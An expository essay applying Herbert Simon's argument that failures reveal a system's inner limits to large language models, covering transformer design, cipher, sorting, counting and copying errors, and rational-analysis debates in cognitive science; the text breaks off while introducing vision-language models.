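# What a neural network's failures under stress reveal about its internal limits

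## Simon's argument and how language models work

Large language models are neural networks that produce text, and chat programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Developers choose a general design and supply an enormous amount of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts that text well. Because nobody writes the rules the network follows, developers know far less about how it works than about what they trained it to do.

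A language model's correct answers reveal little about how it works internally. Canberra is the correct answer to "What is the capital of Australia?", so a completely different kind of machine would give it too. Mistakes may reveal more, but a mistake alone rarely shows whether it came from the training text, the network's design, or just a badly phrased question.

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1968 that people learn about a system's inner workings mostly when it fails.

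### Snow, motors and bridges

In the third edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) describes any made object as an "interface" between two environments. The inner environment is the object's own substance and organization, and the outer environment is the surroundings in which it works. A clock does its job when the two suit each other. A ship's chronometer requires delicate properties to keep time on a pitching deck, but a clock without them may still work well at home. Simon applies the same description to anything that has adapted to its circumstances, such as a bird.

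Dividing things up this way lets us make some predictions with very little knowledge of the thing itself. Someone who looked only at the snow could have predicted that many Arctic animals have white fur, knowing only that the animals are often hostile to one another, rely on sight, and adapt. Economists reason about firms in the same way. If they assume that a firm maximizes profit, they can often work out how a sales tax will change its prices without knowing how anyone inside the firm makes decisions.

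The better a system fits its task, the less an observer can learn from its behaviour about what is inside. If we can predict an animal's white fur from the snow it lives in, the fur is little evidence about the animal's biology. Similarly, clocks driven by weights and clocks driven by batteries show the same time, so an observer can't tell from the time shown which mechanism is inside.

No real system fits its task perfectly, though, and Simon's argument depends on this imperfection. One of his examples is a controller, taken from a 1919 patent, that reverses an electric motor quickly. While the motor can manage the reversals required, an observer learns only what people have used it to do. If they require a faster reversal than its electrical and mechanical properties permit, it falls short in a way that depends on its construction. Similarly, a bridge in normal use is just a smooth level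 surface for vehicles, but engineers learn something about its materials when it is overloaded.

Simon qualified his argument by noting that a taxing environment teaches an observer only about those parts of the inner structure that were "chiefly instrumental in limiting performance". If a motor reverses too slowly, that might be evidence about the weight of its rotor, but not about its bearings if they could have coped with ten times the speed. A single failure therefore reveals at most one limit, and finding the next one requires a different kind of load.

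The bridge analogy also makes the inference from failure to internal limits look safer than it is. Engineers know what load a bridge should carry, so they know when they have exceeded it. When a mind or a language model fails, the tester often does not know whether the task was too demanding or the system had adapted to a different task. A polar bear's camouflage fails on green grass in a zoo because the bear is adapted to snow, and that failure reveals little about its physiology. Some language model errors may be of this kind, so explanations based only on the training task have to be taken seriously.

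### A puzzle, some cards and a chessboard

Simon then applied the method to people, starting with the example of an ant crossing a beach. Drawn on paper, the ant's path is irregular and hard to describe, but the irregularity comes from the pebbles and dunes, and any small creature with the same destination might leave a similar track. He proposed that the same is true of human thinking. People are fairly simple systems, in his view, and their behaviour looks complicated because their surroundings are.

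Simon qualified this claim by counting a person's store of remembered information as part of the environment, not part of the organism. *From Simon's ant to machine learning, a parable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the comparison to language models, with the computer system as the ant and its data as the beach. By Simon's definition, then, whatever a model has absorbed from text belongs to the environment, while its architecture, the parts of the design that developers fix before training, remains internal. Psychologists had already been using the word "architecture" in much the same sense. *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, by Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, defines it as the fixed structure within which the mind's processing takes place.

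Simon's main worked example is a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
--------
  ROBERT
```

The solver gets one hint, D = 5, which leaves 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. At a minute each, trying them all would take a person about three years of forty-hour weeks, so people who solve the puzzle must be using another method.

One improvement is to assign digits one letter at a time, starting from the right, and to abandon a line as soon as it produces a contradiction. Simon counts 68 branches in that search, which takes ten minutes with paper and pencil. A better method needs almost no search. Since D is 5, the right-hand column gives T = 0 and carries 1. The next column adds L to itself plus the carried 1, so R is odd. The leftmost column makes R bigger than 5, so R is 7 or 9. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O, which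 is only possible if E is 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E is 9 and R is 7. The remaining letters follow quickly, giving 526485 + 197485 = 723970.

Once a solver has picked one of these methods, the steps that follow depend on the puzzle, not the solver. Somebody watching could work out which method the solver picked but would learn nothing about neurons. They could learn more about the solver from the mistakes people make when they lose track of which digits they have tried and which conclusions rested on a guess. Simon says that, apart from the choice of method, the small size of short-term memory is the only human characteristic that comes through strongly in this task.

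The second case uses cards with simple designs that vary in features such as shape, colour and size. The experimenter has a rule in mind, such as "yellow", and shows one card at a time. The subject says whether each card fits the rule, and the experimenter says whether the answer was right. An ideal subject would eliminate about half of the remaining rules with every card, so doubling the number of features would require only about one extra card. Real subjects, who have around four seconds per card and nothing to write on, need many more.

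Simon drew two conclusions from this. People do not always discover a good strategy that they could easily learn from a teacher, and even when they know the strategy, they lack the fast memory to carry it out at that speed. He proposed teaching subjects the strategy and giving them twenty or thirty seconds per card, and predicted that they could then do the task without paper. He had not run this experiment, but offered the prediction as a way for others to test the theory. It is the right sort of experiment because it separates a missing skill from a missing capacity. Simon explicitly warned against confusing learned strategies with built-in properties of the underlying system.

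Simon's criterion for a built-in limit was that the same few limits should turn up across very different tasks. He thought two of them explained most laboratory findings, in work ranging from chess and theorem proving to the rote learning of nonsense syllables. The first is that short-term memory holds about seven familiar units, which he called chunks, and only about two if something interrupts. The second is that moving one chunk into long-term memory takes roughly eight seconds. This second limit had been hard to notice because experimenters reported how many repetitions learners needed rather than how much time. When an experimenter showed syllables every two seconds instead of every four, learners needed about twice as many repetitions, so the total learning time hardly changed.

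In a harder test, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players a position from a real game for about five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. Masters replaced twenty-odd pieces almost without error, far more than seven items, while weak players got hardly any right. When the same number of pieces were placed at random, the masters did only slightly better than the weak players. So the masters remembered more because they had bigger chunks, not a bigger store. A castled king with its usual defenders is a single chunk to someone who has seen it many times.

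This argument is somewhat loose, because a theorist who can decide afterwards how large a chunk is can make seven chunks fit many results, and Simon himself claimed constancy only to within a factor of about two. But the criterion is a good one, and it also applies to language models. As Miłkowski explains in *Models of Environment*, inner architecture matters for Simon as a constraint on adaptation that stays the same from one environment to the next. A failure that a language model commits in one task under one wording is a poor candidate for such a constraint. The case is much stronger if the same shortfall appears in arithmetic, spelling and logic puzzles, and scales with the same quantity each time. Unlike Simon, researchers can also change the inner environment, train the altered network on the same text, and see whether the failure goes away.

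### How a transformer works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design researchers at Google introduced in 2017, or close variants. A rough outline of the architecture is enough to understand where it could limit them.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words and often pieces of words. Each token comes from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries that developers compile before training. The network receives each token's number on that list, not its letters. A long word might arrive as two or three numbers, and the numbers themselves don't contain its spelling.

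The network then turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and also receives information about each token's position in the text. It keeps one vector per position and refines these vectors in a series of layers.

Every layer does two things. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. Each position *i* computes a query vector *q*, roughly a description of what would be useful there, and each position *j* offers a key *k* and a value *v*. The network multiplies query and key together to get a score for the match, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

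weight of *j* for *i* = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all positions that *i* may read

where *d* is the length of the query vector. Position *i* then receives the average of the values, weighted accordingly. In "The lawyer lost the file because she", the position of "she" could put most of its weight on "lawyer" and so pick up information about who "she" is. The second thing a layer does is to process each position's vector separately, with no exchange between them.

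The phrase "that *i* may read" refers to the causal mask, which lets each position read itself and earlier positions but not later ones. In training, the network predicts the next token at every position of a text at once, and without the mask it could copy the answer from one place to the right. Because of the mask, every position can read the first token of a text, but only the last position can read the last token.

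The mask is stricter than the training task, although both run from left to right. When a model predicts the tenth token, the task would allow the third position to attend to the fifth, because both tokens are already known. The mask prevents this. Designers could choose otherwise, and in some models they have, so the mask is part of the architecture rather than a consequence of the task.

Each layer adds its result to the vector it received rather than overwriting it, so a step *f* turns the vector *x* into *x* + *f*(*x*). Engineers call this a residual connection. It lets the original information about a token reach the final layer along with whatever the layers have added, and it makes very deep networks trainable.

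A layer processes all positions at the same time, but the layers have to run in order because each needs the output of the one below. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary being the next one. The number of layers is fixed, at around a hundred in large models. This limits the serial depth of a forward pass, which is the number of steps that must run in sequence because each needs the result of the last. Every forward pass uses the same number of layers, whether the question would take a person two steps or two thousand.

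Training starts with next-token prediction. The network assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability. It then slightly adjusts every adjustable number in the network in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this produces a network that predicts text very well. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, human ratings, and problems with answers that a program can check. These later stages have different objectives, so anyone explaining a current model by its training task has to say which stage they mean.

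To write text, the model picks a token from the probabilities, adds it to the end of the input, and runs another forward pass. This lets the model use chain of thought, in which it writes out intermediate steps before its answer and can read them back. Writing five hundred tokens of working takes five hundred forward passes in sequence. A result from the last layer can only get back to the first layer as a written token, so the model has to write out intermediate results to carry out more sequential steps than it has layers. The written steps help the model in roughly the way that paper and pencil would have helped Simon's subjects.

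### Explaining behaviour from the task alone

Someone might hope to explain a language model's behaviour from its training, just as we explain an arctic animal's white fur by the snow around it. A task-level account does this by deriving behaviour from the training objective and data, without referring to tokens, masks or layers.

Psychology has a developed method of this type, and an argument about its scope. *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis* (Anderson, 1988) describes the method. A researcher specifies the system's goals precisely, builds a formal model of the environment to which it has adapted, and makes minimal assumptions about its computational limits. The researcher then derives the best possible behaviour from those assumptions and compares it with experimental results. If the predictions are wrong, the researcher repeats the process.

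Anderson questioned what he called signature phenomena, findings that theorists present as clear evidence of a particular mental mechanism. One came from his own earlier theory. People who have memorized several facts about a lawyer take longer to recognize any one of them, such as "The lawyer is in the park", than people who have memorized only one. Anderson had explained this by a fixed amount of activation that spreads from the concept "lawyer" and divides among the paths leading from it. The rational analysis predicts the same result without spreading activation. If there are *n* facts about the lawyer, each has about a 1/*n* chance of being relevant, so a memory that retrieves facts in order of likely usefulness will take longer to reach any one of them. The usual experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because the number of facts and the probability of needing each one change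 together. In a 1976 experiment, Anderson varied them separately, and recognition speed depended on the probability.

He concluded that signature phenomena reveal very little about the inside of the head and a lot about the world outside it. This is slightly overstated, since, as he granted, spreading activation could still be the mechanism that computes the probability. But it is a sound warning, because an error pattern that seems characteristic of an architecture may follow from the statistics of the environment. Researchers can find out which is responsible by varying the architecture and the statistics independently.

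Now for the ambiguity. Anderson's procedure includes assumptions about computational costs, and at the end of the paper he lists "computational limitations" beside the goals and the world as the place where the real theory lies. In his analysis of memory this was a small thing. A system should stop searching when

*P* × *C*(miss) < (1 − *P*) × *C*(fetch)

where *P* is the probability that the next memory is the one needed, *C*(miss) is the cost of failing to retrieve a memory that was needed, and *C*(fetch) is the cost of retrieving one that was not. The cost of fetching was the only place where the machinery came in. But nothing in the procedure says how much machinery a theorist may put there. Anderson (2025), in *Rational Analysis*, describes the early work as deliberately light on computational assumptions and presents resource-rational analysis as an extension of it, in which people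 make optimal use of components that have limits.

Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) argue that the limits of the information-processing mechanism help to define the problem that the mind solves optimally. When a prediction fails, they revise their theory of the limits and keep the assumption of optimality without testing it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, defends this approach, which he calls bounded rational analysis. He says that Anderson's original version doesn't tell theorists what to do next when they cannot make goals, environment and behaviour fit together. In the bounded version, they start their inquiry from that mismatch, because it points to some feature of the architecture that they had left out. He compares this to gravity research after Newton, where discrepancies between predicted and observed orbits became evidence for further details.

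A failure can be "explained by the task" in a broad sense, where the task includes the machine's limits, or in a narrow sense, where it includes only the objective and the data. The broad version may well be the better research programme for discovering an architecture, but it is useless for deciding whether the architecture caused a failure. If the causal mask and the number of layers are part of the problem's definition, every failure they cause counts as the best available solution to that problem, so no failure could prove the account wrong. The narrow version can be proved wrong, which makes it worth testing, and from here on "task-level account" refers only to that version.

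Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) present the current form of the narrow version in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. At the first level, they explain a model's behaviour by its training objective, citing experiments by McCoy and colleagues in which accuracy depended on how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text. They use the other two levels to explain behaviour that departs from the ideal solution. They also accept that poor performance under particular conditions need not mean a lack of ability.

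Theorists who apply rational analysis to people have to guess at the objective, but a language model's objective is known because, as Ku and colleagues stress, people wrote it down. Critics of the method, Simon among them, complained that the theorist could make up an environment to fit the data. Anderson answers that for memory there is some independent evidence, since words recur in *New York Times* headlines with statistics similar to those his model assumed. But the training text of many leading language models is not available outside the companies that made them, so claims that something must be rare in that text remain easy to make and hard to check.

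Applying the narrow account means asking whether someone who knew the training objective and the text, but nothing about tokenizers, masks or layers, could have predicted the failure. If so, a network with a quite different design, trained on the same text with the same objective, should fail in the same way.

Four failures make the question concrete. Tokenization errors are mistakes about letters and digits, such as miscounting the letters in a word, made by models that receive text in larger pieces. The reversal curse occurs when a model trained only on statements running from A to B fails to answer with A when asked about B. Position bias means that how well a model uses information depends on where it appears in the input, and models often use information in the middle less well. The limit on serial computation affects problems whose steps must be done in order, since these can need more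 steps than a single forward pass contains.

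## The view that the training task explains the failures

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed task-level account of language model errors. Autoregression is next-token prediction. McCoy and colleagues call their method the teleological approach, from the Greek *telos*, "goal", because it infers a system's probable behavior from the problem the system developed to solve.

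The same reasoning predicts that animals living in snow will have white fur. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer version of the same work, applies it to Clark's nutcracker. This bird buries thousands of seeds a year and has a better spatial memory than a related bird that depends less on buried seeds.

McCoy and colleagues think chat models are in a similar position to the polar bear on green grass. Developers train them mostly to predict internet text, and people then ask them to sort lists and decode ciphers. If the comparison holds, the models should show traces of text prediction even in tasks where the right answer doesn't depend on how common a piece of text is.

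Following Anderson, they define a model's problem by its objective, its training text and its architecture, so strictly speaking their explanation is the broad kind. But their predictions assume only one thing about the machine, that a neural network is a statistical system. The predictions don't depend on any details of tokenizers, masks or layers, so they are a good test of the narrow account.

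### From text prediction to wrong answers

The running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13, called rot-13, is common on internet forums, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Decoding means shifting every letter back, which gives exactly one right answer whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or a strange one.

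A language model answers by assigning probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Call the prompt, including the coded message, the input, and call the reply the output. The most probable reply is the one that maximizes P(output | input), the probability of the output given the input. Bayes' rule lets us rewrite this:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) ÷ P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate reply, so it has no effect on which one wins. The best reply is therefore the one that maximizes

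P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate fits the coded message. The second, the prior, measures how common the candidate is as a piece of text, whatever the message was.

In a cipher, the likelihood ought to settle the matter. The right decoding has a likelihood of 1 and every other candidate has a likelihood of 0, and multiplying 0 by even a very large prior still gives 0. But a trained network's estimates are rarely exactly 0 or 1. One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In rot-13 "owl" becomes "bjy", while "own" would have become "bja". Suppose that a network handles the cipher a little imprecisely, and gives the right sentence a likelihood of 0.9 and the version with "own" a likelihood of 0.001. If the wrong sentence is *r* times as common as the right one, and these are the only two candidates,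 the wrong one has probability

0.001 × *r* ÷ (0.001 × *r* + 0.9)

If the wrong sentence is 2,000 times as common, the probability is 2 ÷ 2.9, or 0.69, and the network will probably write "own". If it is only 10 times as common, the probability is about 0.01. The two sentences are equally likely when *r* is 900. The table shows the same calculation for a network with a hundred times less noise and for a network with no noise.

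| Likelihood of the wrong sentence | 10 times as common | 2,000 times as common | 1,000,000 times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network with no noise never makes these mistakes. A more precise network makes fewer of them, and only on more unusual sentences, but the mistakes still tend towards common text.

McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe the problem. They expect any system that approximately solves it to behave in roughly this way, whatever goes on inside it, and they don't claim that networks compute the two factors separately.

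The analysis leads to three predictions. Models should do better when the correct answer is probable text. They should also do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity, because a network gets less training on rare tasks and its likelihood estimates for them will be noisier. The probability of the input should matter less often, mainly when the answer depends on something the network could have learned only by seeing that particular input in training.

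### The experiments on GPT-4 and its contemporaries

The 2024 paper covers five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0) and 11 tasks. Most of the tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well on any input. Besides ciphers, they include reversing a list of words, counting, sorting, and swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. The researchers chose tasks that models would sometimes get wrong, since they couldn't tell which cases were harder if a model made no errors. They asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning, and used a spelling test to check that the models could identify the letters in their tokens.

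To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers started with ordinary sentences from a news site. They had a language model replace some words with unlikely ones that kept the grammar intact, then shuffled the words, which gave sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They estimated the probabilities with GPT-2, an older model. To estimate how common each task was in the models' training text, they used C4, a large public collection of web text, as a stand-in.

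The table gives some of GPT-4's results from the two versions of the paper. The counting figures are those that Ku and colleagues quote.

| What varied | Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |
| Answer | Counting letters in a list | 97% (30 letters) | 17% (29 letters) |
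| Task | Decoding a shift cipher | at least 50% (rot-13) | under 3% (rot-12) |
| Task | Sorting words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse) |
| Input | Giving a public figure's birthday | 99% (famous) | 23% (obscure) |

Rot-13 is over 100 times as common as rot-12 in web text. GPT-4 did well only on the three most common shifts, 1, 3 and 13. Claude 3 could also decode some rare shifts, but it too did best on 13.

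Some of these gaps could be due to difficulty rather than probability, so the most convincing comparisons hold difficulty fixed. Rot-13 shifts each letter 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21%, where the correct output is improbable gibberish.

Sorting tests give similar evidence. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending numerical order appear about equally often. GPT-4 was much worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order, but it sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%). For counting, the researchers compared numbers that people write often with nearby numbers that they write rarely. The two groups had the same average value, but accuracy was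 much higher for the common numbers.

The wrong answers also fit the account. When the researchers changed one word in an ordinary sentence and encoded the result in rot-13, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the ordinary version more often than the correct one. In one case, a sentence about people whose names "were chanted" for security reasons was decoded as saying that their names "were changed". On rare shifts, GPT-4 often produced famous sayings. It decoded one message about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". In the formula, the likelihoods for rare shifts are almost the same for every candidate, so the prior almost entirely determines the answer.

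The simple version can't explain one kind of error. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 turned "This decision" into "This decryption", although "decryption" is a much rarer word, apparently because the instructions were about ciphers. The formula can account for this if the prior is the probability of the answer *given everything else in the prompt*. That is probably the right way to read it, but it makes the account harder to refute, because a theorist can more easily decide afterwards what counted as probable.

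The probability of the input made a large difference on only one task, giving a person's date of birth. On most of the others it had little or no effect. The birthday result was expected, because the network can't work out a date of birth from a name and must have learned it.

Together, these results are strong evidence that text statistics influence the errors of this generation of models. They are weaker evidence that architecture doesn't matter, because all five models are transformers, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. A network of a very different design might fail differently.

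### Models that reason before they answer

GPT-4 had to decode whole sentences without writing out any intermediate steps. If it decodes letter by letter, it should make fewer errors, and on the teleological account the remaining errors should still tend towards common text.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4 on decoding seven-letter words written in shift ciphers. GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts without chain of thought and averaged 32% with it. On rot-13, its accuracy with chain of thought ranged from 26% for nonsense strings to 70% for common words.

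Some of the errors are visible because the model wrote down its steps. If the steps gave S, T, A and Z, the model might finish by writing "STAY". This helps when the intended word is "stay" and one of the steps went wrong. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 got at least one letter wrong but still finished with the right word in 34 of 100 trials on common words, compared with 1 of 100 on nonsense strings. It got the letters right but gave a wrong final answer 7 times with common words and 14 times with nonsense strings.

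*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes a transcript in which GPT-4o described the decoding method correctly and then decoded "udnler coptzh", with a shift of 3, as "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right. The first should have been "rakibo", but the model wrote an English word of the same length.

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their earlier tests on o1. It did much better overall than the earlier models, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

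On the original test sets, o1 no longer did much better on common variants of a task than on rare ones. The researchers suspected that the tests had become too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was again better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It was also better at decoding rot-13 than rot-12 when the hidden message was improbable.

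OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported how many tokens it took, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty. The model tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9% accuracy. The rarer task took far more tokens, a difference that a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

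All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. No one seems to have published a rerun of the whole design on models from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence about current models is indirect.

Some evidence suggests that the effect has nearly vanished from easy tasks because models rarely get them wrong any more. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test on six recent models. They were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with reasoning set to high. On one of the five items, GPT-5.4 went from 0 to 100 correct answers out of 100. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition.

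The evidence on ciphers comes from somewhat older models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested automatically generated instructions on models including o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and found that better instructions improved accuracy most on the less common shifts. So at least part of the drop in accuracy on rare tasks can be fixed. In *CipherBank* (2025), every model tested, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, made many errors on names in two of the ciphers. That fits the account reasonably well, since the rest of a sentence seldom reveals a name, but the models also failed on those ciphers for other reasons.

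The best recent evidence that the effect persists comes from counting. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked more than 100 model variants to count repeated items, such as a row of the letter *a* separated by commas, in increasingly long lists. Each model counted accurately up to some length and then failed abruptly. Beyond that length, answers clustered on multiples of 10 and 100, and the most frequent wrong answer was 500, even when the true count was far from it. Models that reasoned first often used several times as many tokens for little or no gain. So current models still favour common answers, but this shows only when a task is hard enough to produce errors.

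### Where the noise comes from

The explanation depends on a likelihood that the training task doesn't supply. In the owl example, the prior could change the answer only because the network gave "own" a likelihood of 0.001 when the true value was 0. A perfect predictor would not make this error, however common the wrong sentence was.

The training objective penalizes the error. If a training text contains a coded message followed by its solution, and the solution includes the word "owl", any probability that the network puts on "own" there adds to its penalty. Someone who knew only the objective, and assumed that the network had met it perfectly, would predict perfect decoding. The noise must have another source, such as the network's limited size, the way it learned, or the fixed amount of computation it can do before each token. The task therefore explains the direction of the error but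 not why the error occurs. Any other task-based explanation, including one for position bias, should be tested by asking whether a perfect predictor would make the same mistake.

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that in principle the likelihood alone should decide the answer, but that in practice a model's estimates are unlikely to be perfect. The second claim is hard to dispute, but it is about networks rather than text prediction.

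A shortage of data can explain the noise in some tasks, since nobody can learn a task properly from a handful of examples. It doesn't explain the noise in ciphers well, because the prompt stated the rule and the training text certainly contained the alphabet, so an ideal learner would have had no real doubt about how to decode rot-12. The explanation is also weak for birthdays. Everybody in that test had a birthday listed on Wikipedia, which was almost certainly in the training text, and a learner with perfect memory would have needed to see each date only once.

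A better defence is that every real learner is imperfect, so we can assume some noise without knowing the design, just as we can predict that Arctic animals will have white fur without knowing how fur grows. I think this defence works for the direction of the errors.

McCoy and colleagues expect similar effects in any system that models text statistically, even one that doesn't predict the next token. If they are right, the statistics of the text matter more to these effects than the particular training objective.

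The defence doesn't predict how much noise there will be or where it will start, and the evidence suggests that both depend on the network's internals. Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy depended on how many places it had to move each letter, as well as on how common the answer and the shift were. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered for the largest shifts, with a separate peak at 13. The pattern fitted a model that takes the shorter way round the alphabet, so that a shift of *n* needs min(*n*, 26 − *n*) steps, each with some risk of error. When GPT-4 was given an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, it made almost no mistakes. It could therefore do the underlying arithmetic, and the noise came from how it handled letters.

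The counting results separate the two influences more clearly. Below its limit, a model shows no sign of favouring round numbers, as the formula implies for a network without noise. In Gemma 3, whose internals can be inspected, Dai and Fan found a signal that rose in step with the number of items. It broke down at the same point as the answers, which first went wrong at 27 items and then settled on 60 and later 100. The frequency of round numbers in text can explain why the model guessed 60, but not why it started guessing at 27 items. In several models, the limit also moved when the researchers changed only the repeated character or the separator.

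Copying is harder for the task-level account to explain, because a change of architecture reduces the failure. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings such as long runs of 0s and 1s. All three often failed, and they did worse when the string contained more exact repetition. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the output-probability account seems to predict the opposite result. A defender could reply that the few irregular digits in a repetitive string are very improbable, and that a model that replaces them with the expected digits is making the same kind of error as one that turns "owl" into "own".

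Wen and colleagues instead blame the way transformers represent position. Many places in a repetitive string look alike, and the network loses track of which one it is copying. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, with a different scheme that gives each token a row and a column. After further training on copying, these models copied much better than models with the usual scheme, while their common-sense reasoning stayed about the same. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model, still failed after the same training. If the training text and objective alone caused the failures, changing how the network represents position should have made little difference.

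Some critics point to models that do better. McCoy and colleagues reply that they claim only that some cases are harder than others for a language model, not that a model is unable to do them. Testing both kinds of case under the same conditions is enough to support that claim. Chain of thought and larger models raised the scores in their experiments, but the differences between probable and improbable cases remained. In informal trials, a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks. They take this as support for their view, since they would expect a program's accuracy not to depend on how common an answer is.

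This is a fair reply to anyone who reads the cipher results as proof of a permanent limit. But either an architectural limit or a fixable gap could make one case harder than another, so researchers can't use the difference in difficulty to tell which is responsible. That difference also becomes hard to test once a model gets both cases right, unless researchers have another measure of difficulty, such as o1's token counts.

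The approach is more reliable as a guide to designing tests. Someone building a rot-13 benchmark would naturally encode many ordinary sentences, perhaps adding checks for punctuation and for letters that wrap around the end of the alphabet. Very few of those sentences would be improbable, so the benchmark would miss the drop in accuracy from 51% to 13%.

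## The view that failures reveal how the system is built

The training task helps explain why a language model's mistakes tend towards common text, but not why the model makes those mistakes at all. Researchers who treat failures as evidence about a system's inner workings start with what the task leaves unexplained. Fleig-Goldstein compares their reasoning to marking an exam. Two students who give the same right answer probably each worked it out, but two who give the same wrong answer may well have cheated. By the same reasoning, shared mistakes are better evidence that a model and a person work alike than shared successes are.

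### From a mistake to an inner limit

In 1972, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell described studying a task's demands to find out "by elimination" which parts of behaviour come from the psychology of the person doing it. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) illustrates this with the end of a chess game. The rules and the wish to win are enough to explain a player's right moves, but if the player makes wrong moves, or keeps choosing the same one of two equally good moves, the explanation has to involve how the player thinks.

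Researchers can repeat this elimination. They work out what an ideal solver would do, measure where the real system differs, and propose a specific internal limit that would cause the difference. They then work out the best that a solver with that limit could do. Any remaining difference between that solver and the real system is a clue to the next limit.

Fleig-Goldstein argues that astronomers made progress on gravity in much the same way. Newton's law gives exact orbits if the list of bodies pulling on a planet is complete, so when a planet strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers could look for something they had left out. For a long time Jupiter and Saturn did not move as predicted because astronomers had left out a subtle effect of the two planets' pull on each other. Once they included it, they could see a discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus that the earlier error had hidden, and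 this led them to discover Neptune in 1846.

Resource-rational analysis, the extension of Anderson's method to minds with limited resources, also works by repeated correction. Out of all the procedures that a mind could carry out, Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, pick the one that maximizes

expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumed limits or the description of the task. Lieder and Griffiths offer this as a method for finding mechanisms, and they think it is too early to know how close people come to making the best use of their resources.

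Fleig-Goldstein's main example is how people sort things into categories. Suppose somebody wants to know which insects sting. An ideal solver would consider every possible grouping of the insects seen so far and update the probability of each after every new insect. Nobody could do this for long, since there are 115,975 ways to divide even ten insects into groups.

People consistently depart from the ideal in two ways. Their answers depend on the order in which they saw the examples, and they match probabilities. If the ideal solver gives one grouping a 90% chance of being right and another 10%, about 90% of people choose the first and 10% choose the second. Someone who always chose the first would be right 90% of the time, whereas someone who matched probabilities would be right 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Sanborn and colleagues reproduced both patterns with a model that stores only one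 grouping at a time and picks it at random according to its probability.

That result led to a new discrepancy. Thomas Icard found in simulations that keeping ten groupings in mind works better than keeping one, but that going from one to two helps very little. Adding the second would be worthwhile only if the resources it used were worth less than 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer. So if people make the best use of their resources, a second grouping must use more than that.

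### Finding one object among many

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text. Most add a network to a language model that cuts a picture into patches and turns each into a vector, which the language model processes much as it processes tokens. These models are a convenient test of this method because the ideal solution to some visual tasks is obvious. For example, whether a picture contains a green L does not depend on how many other letters it contains.

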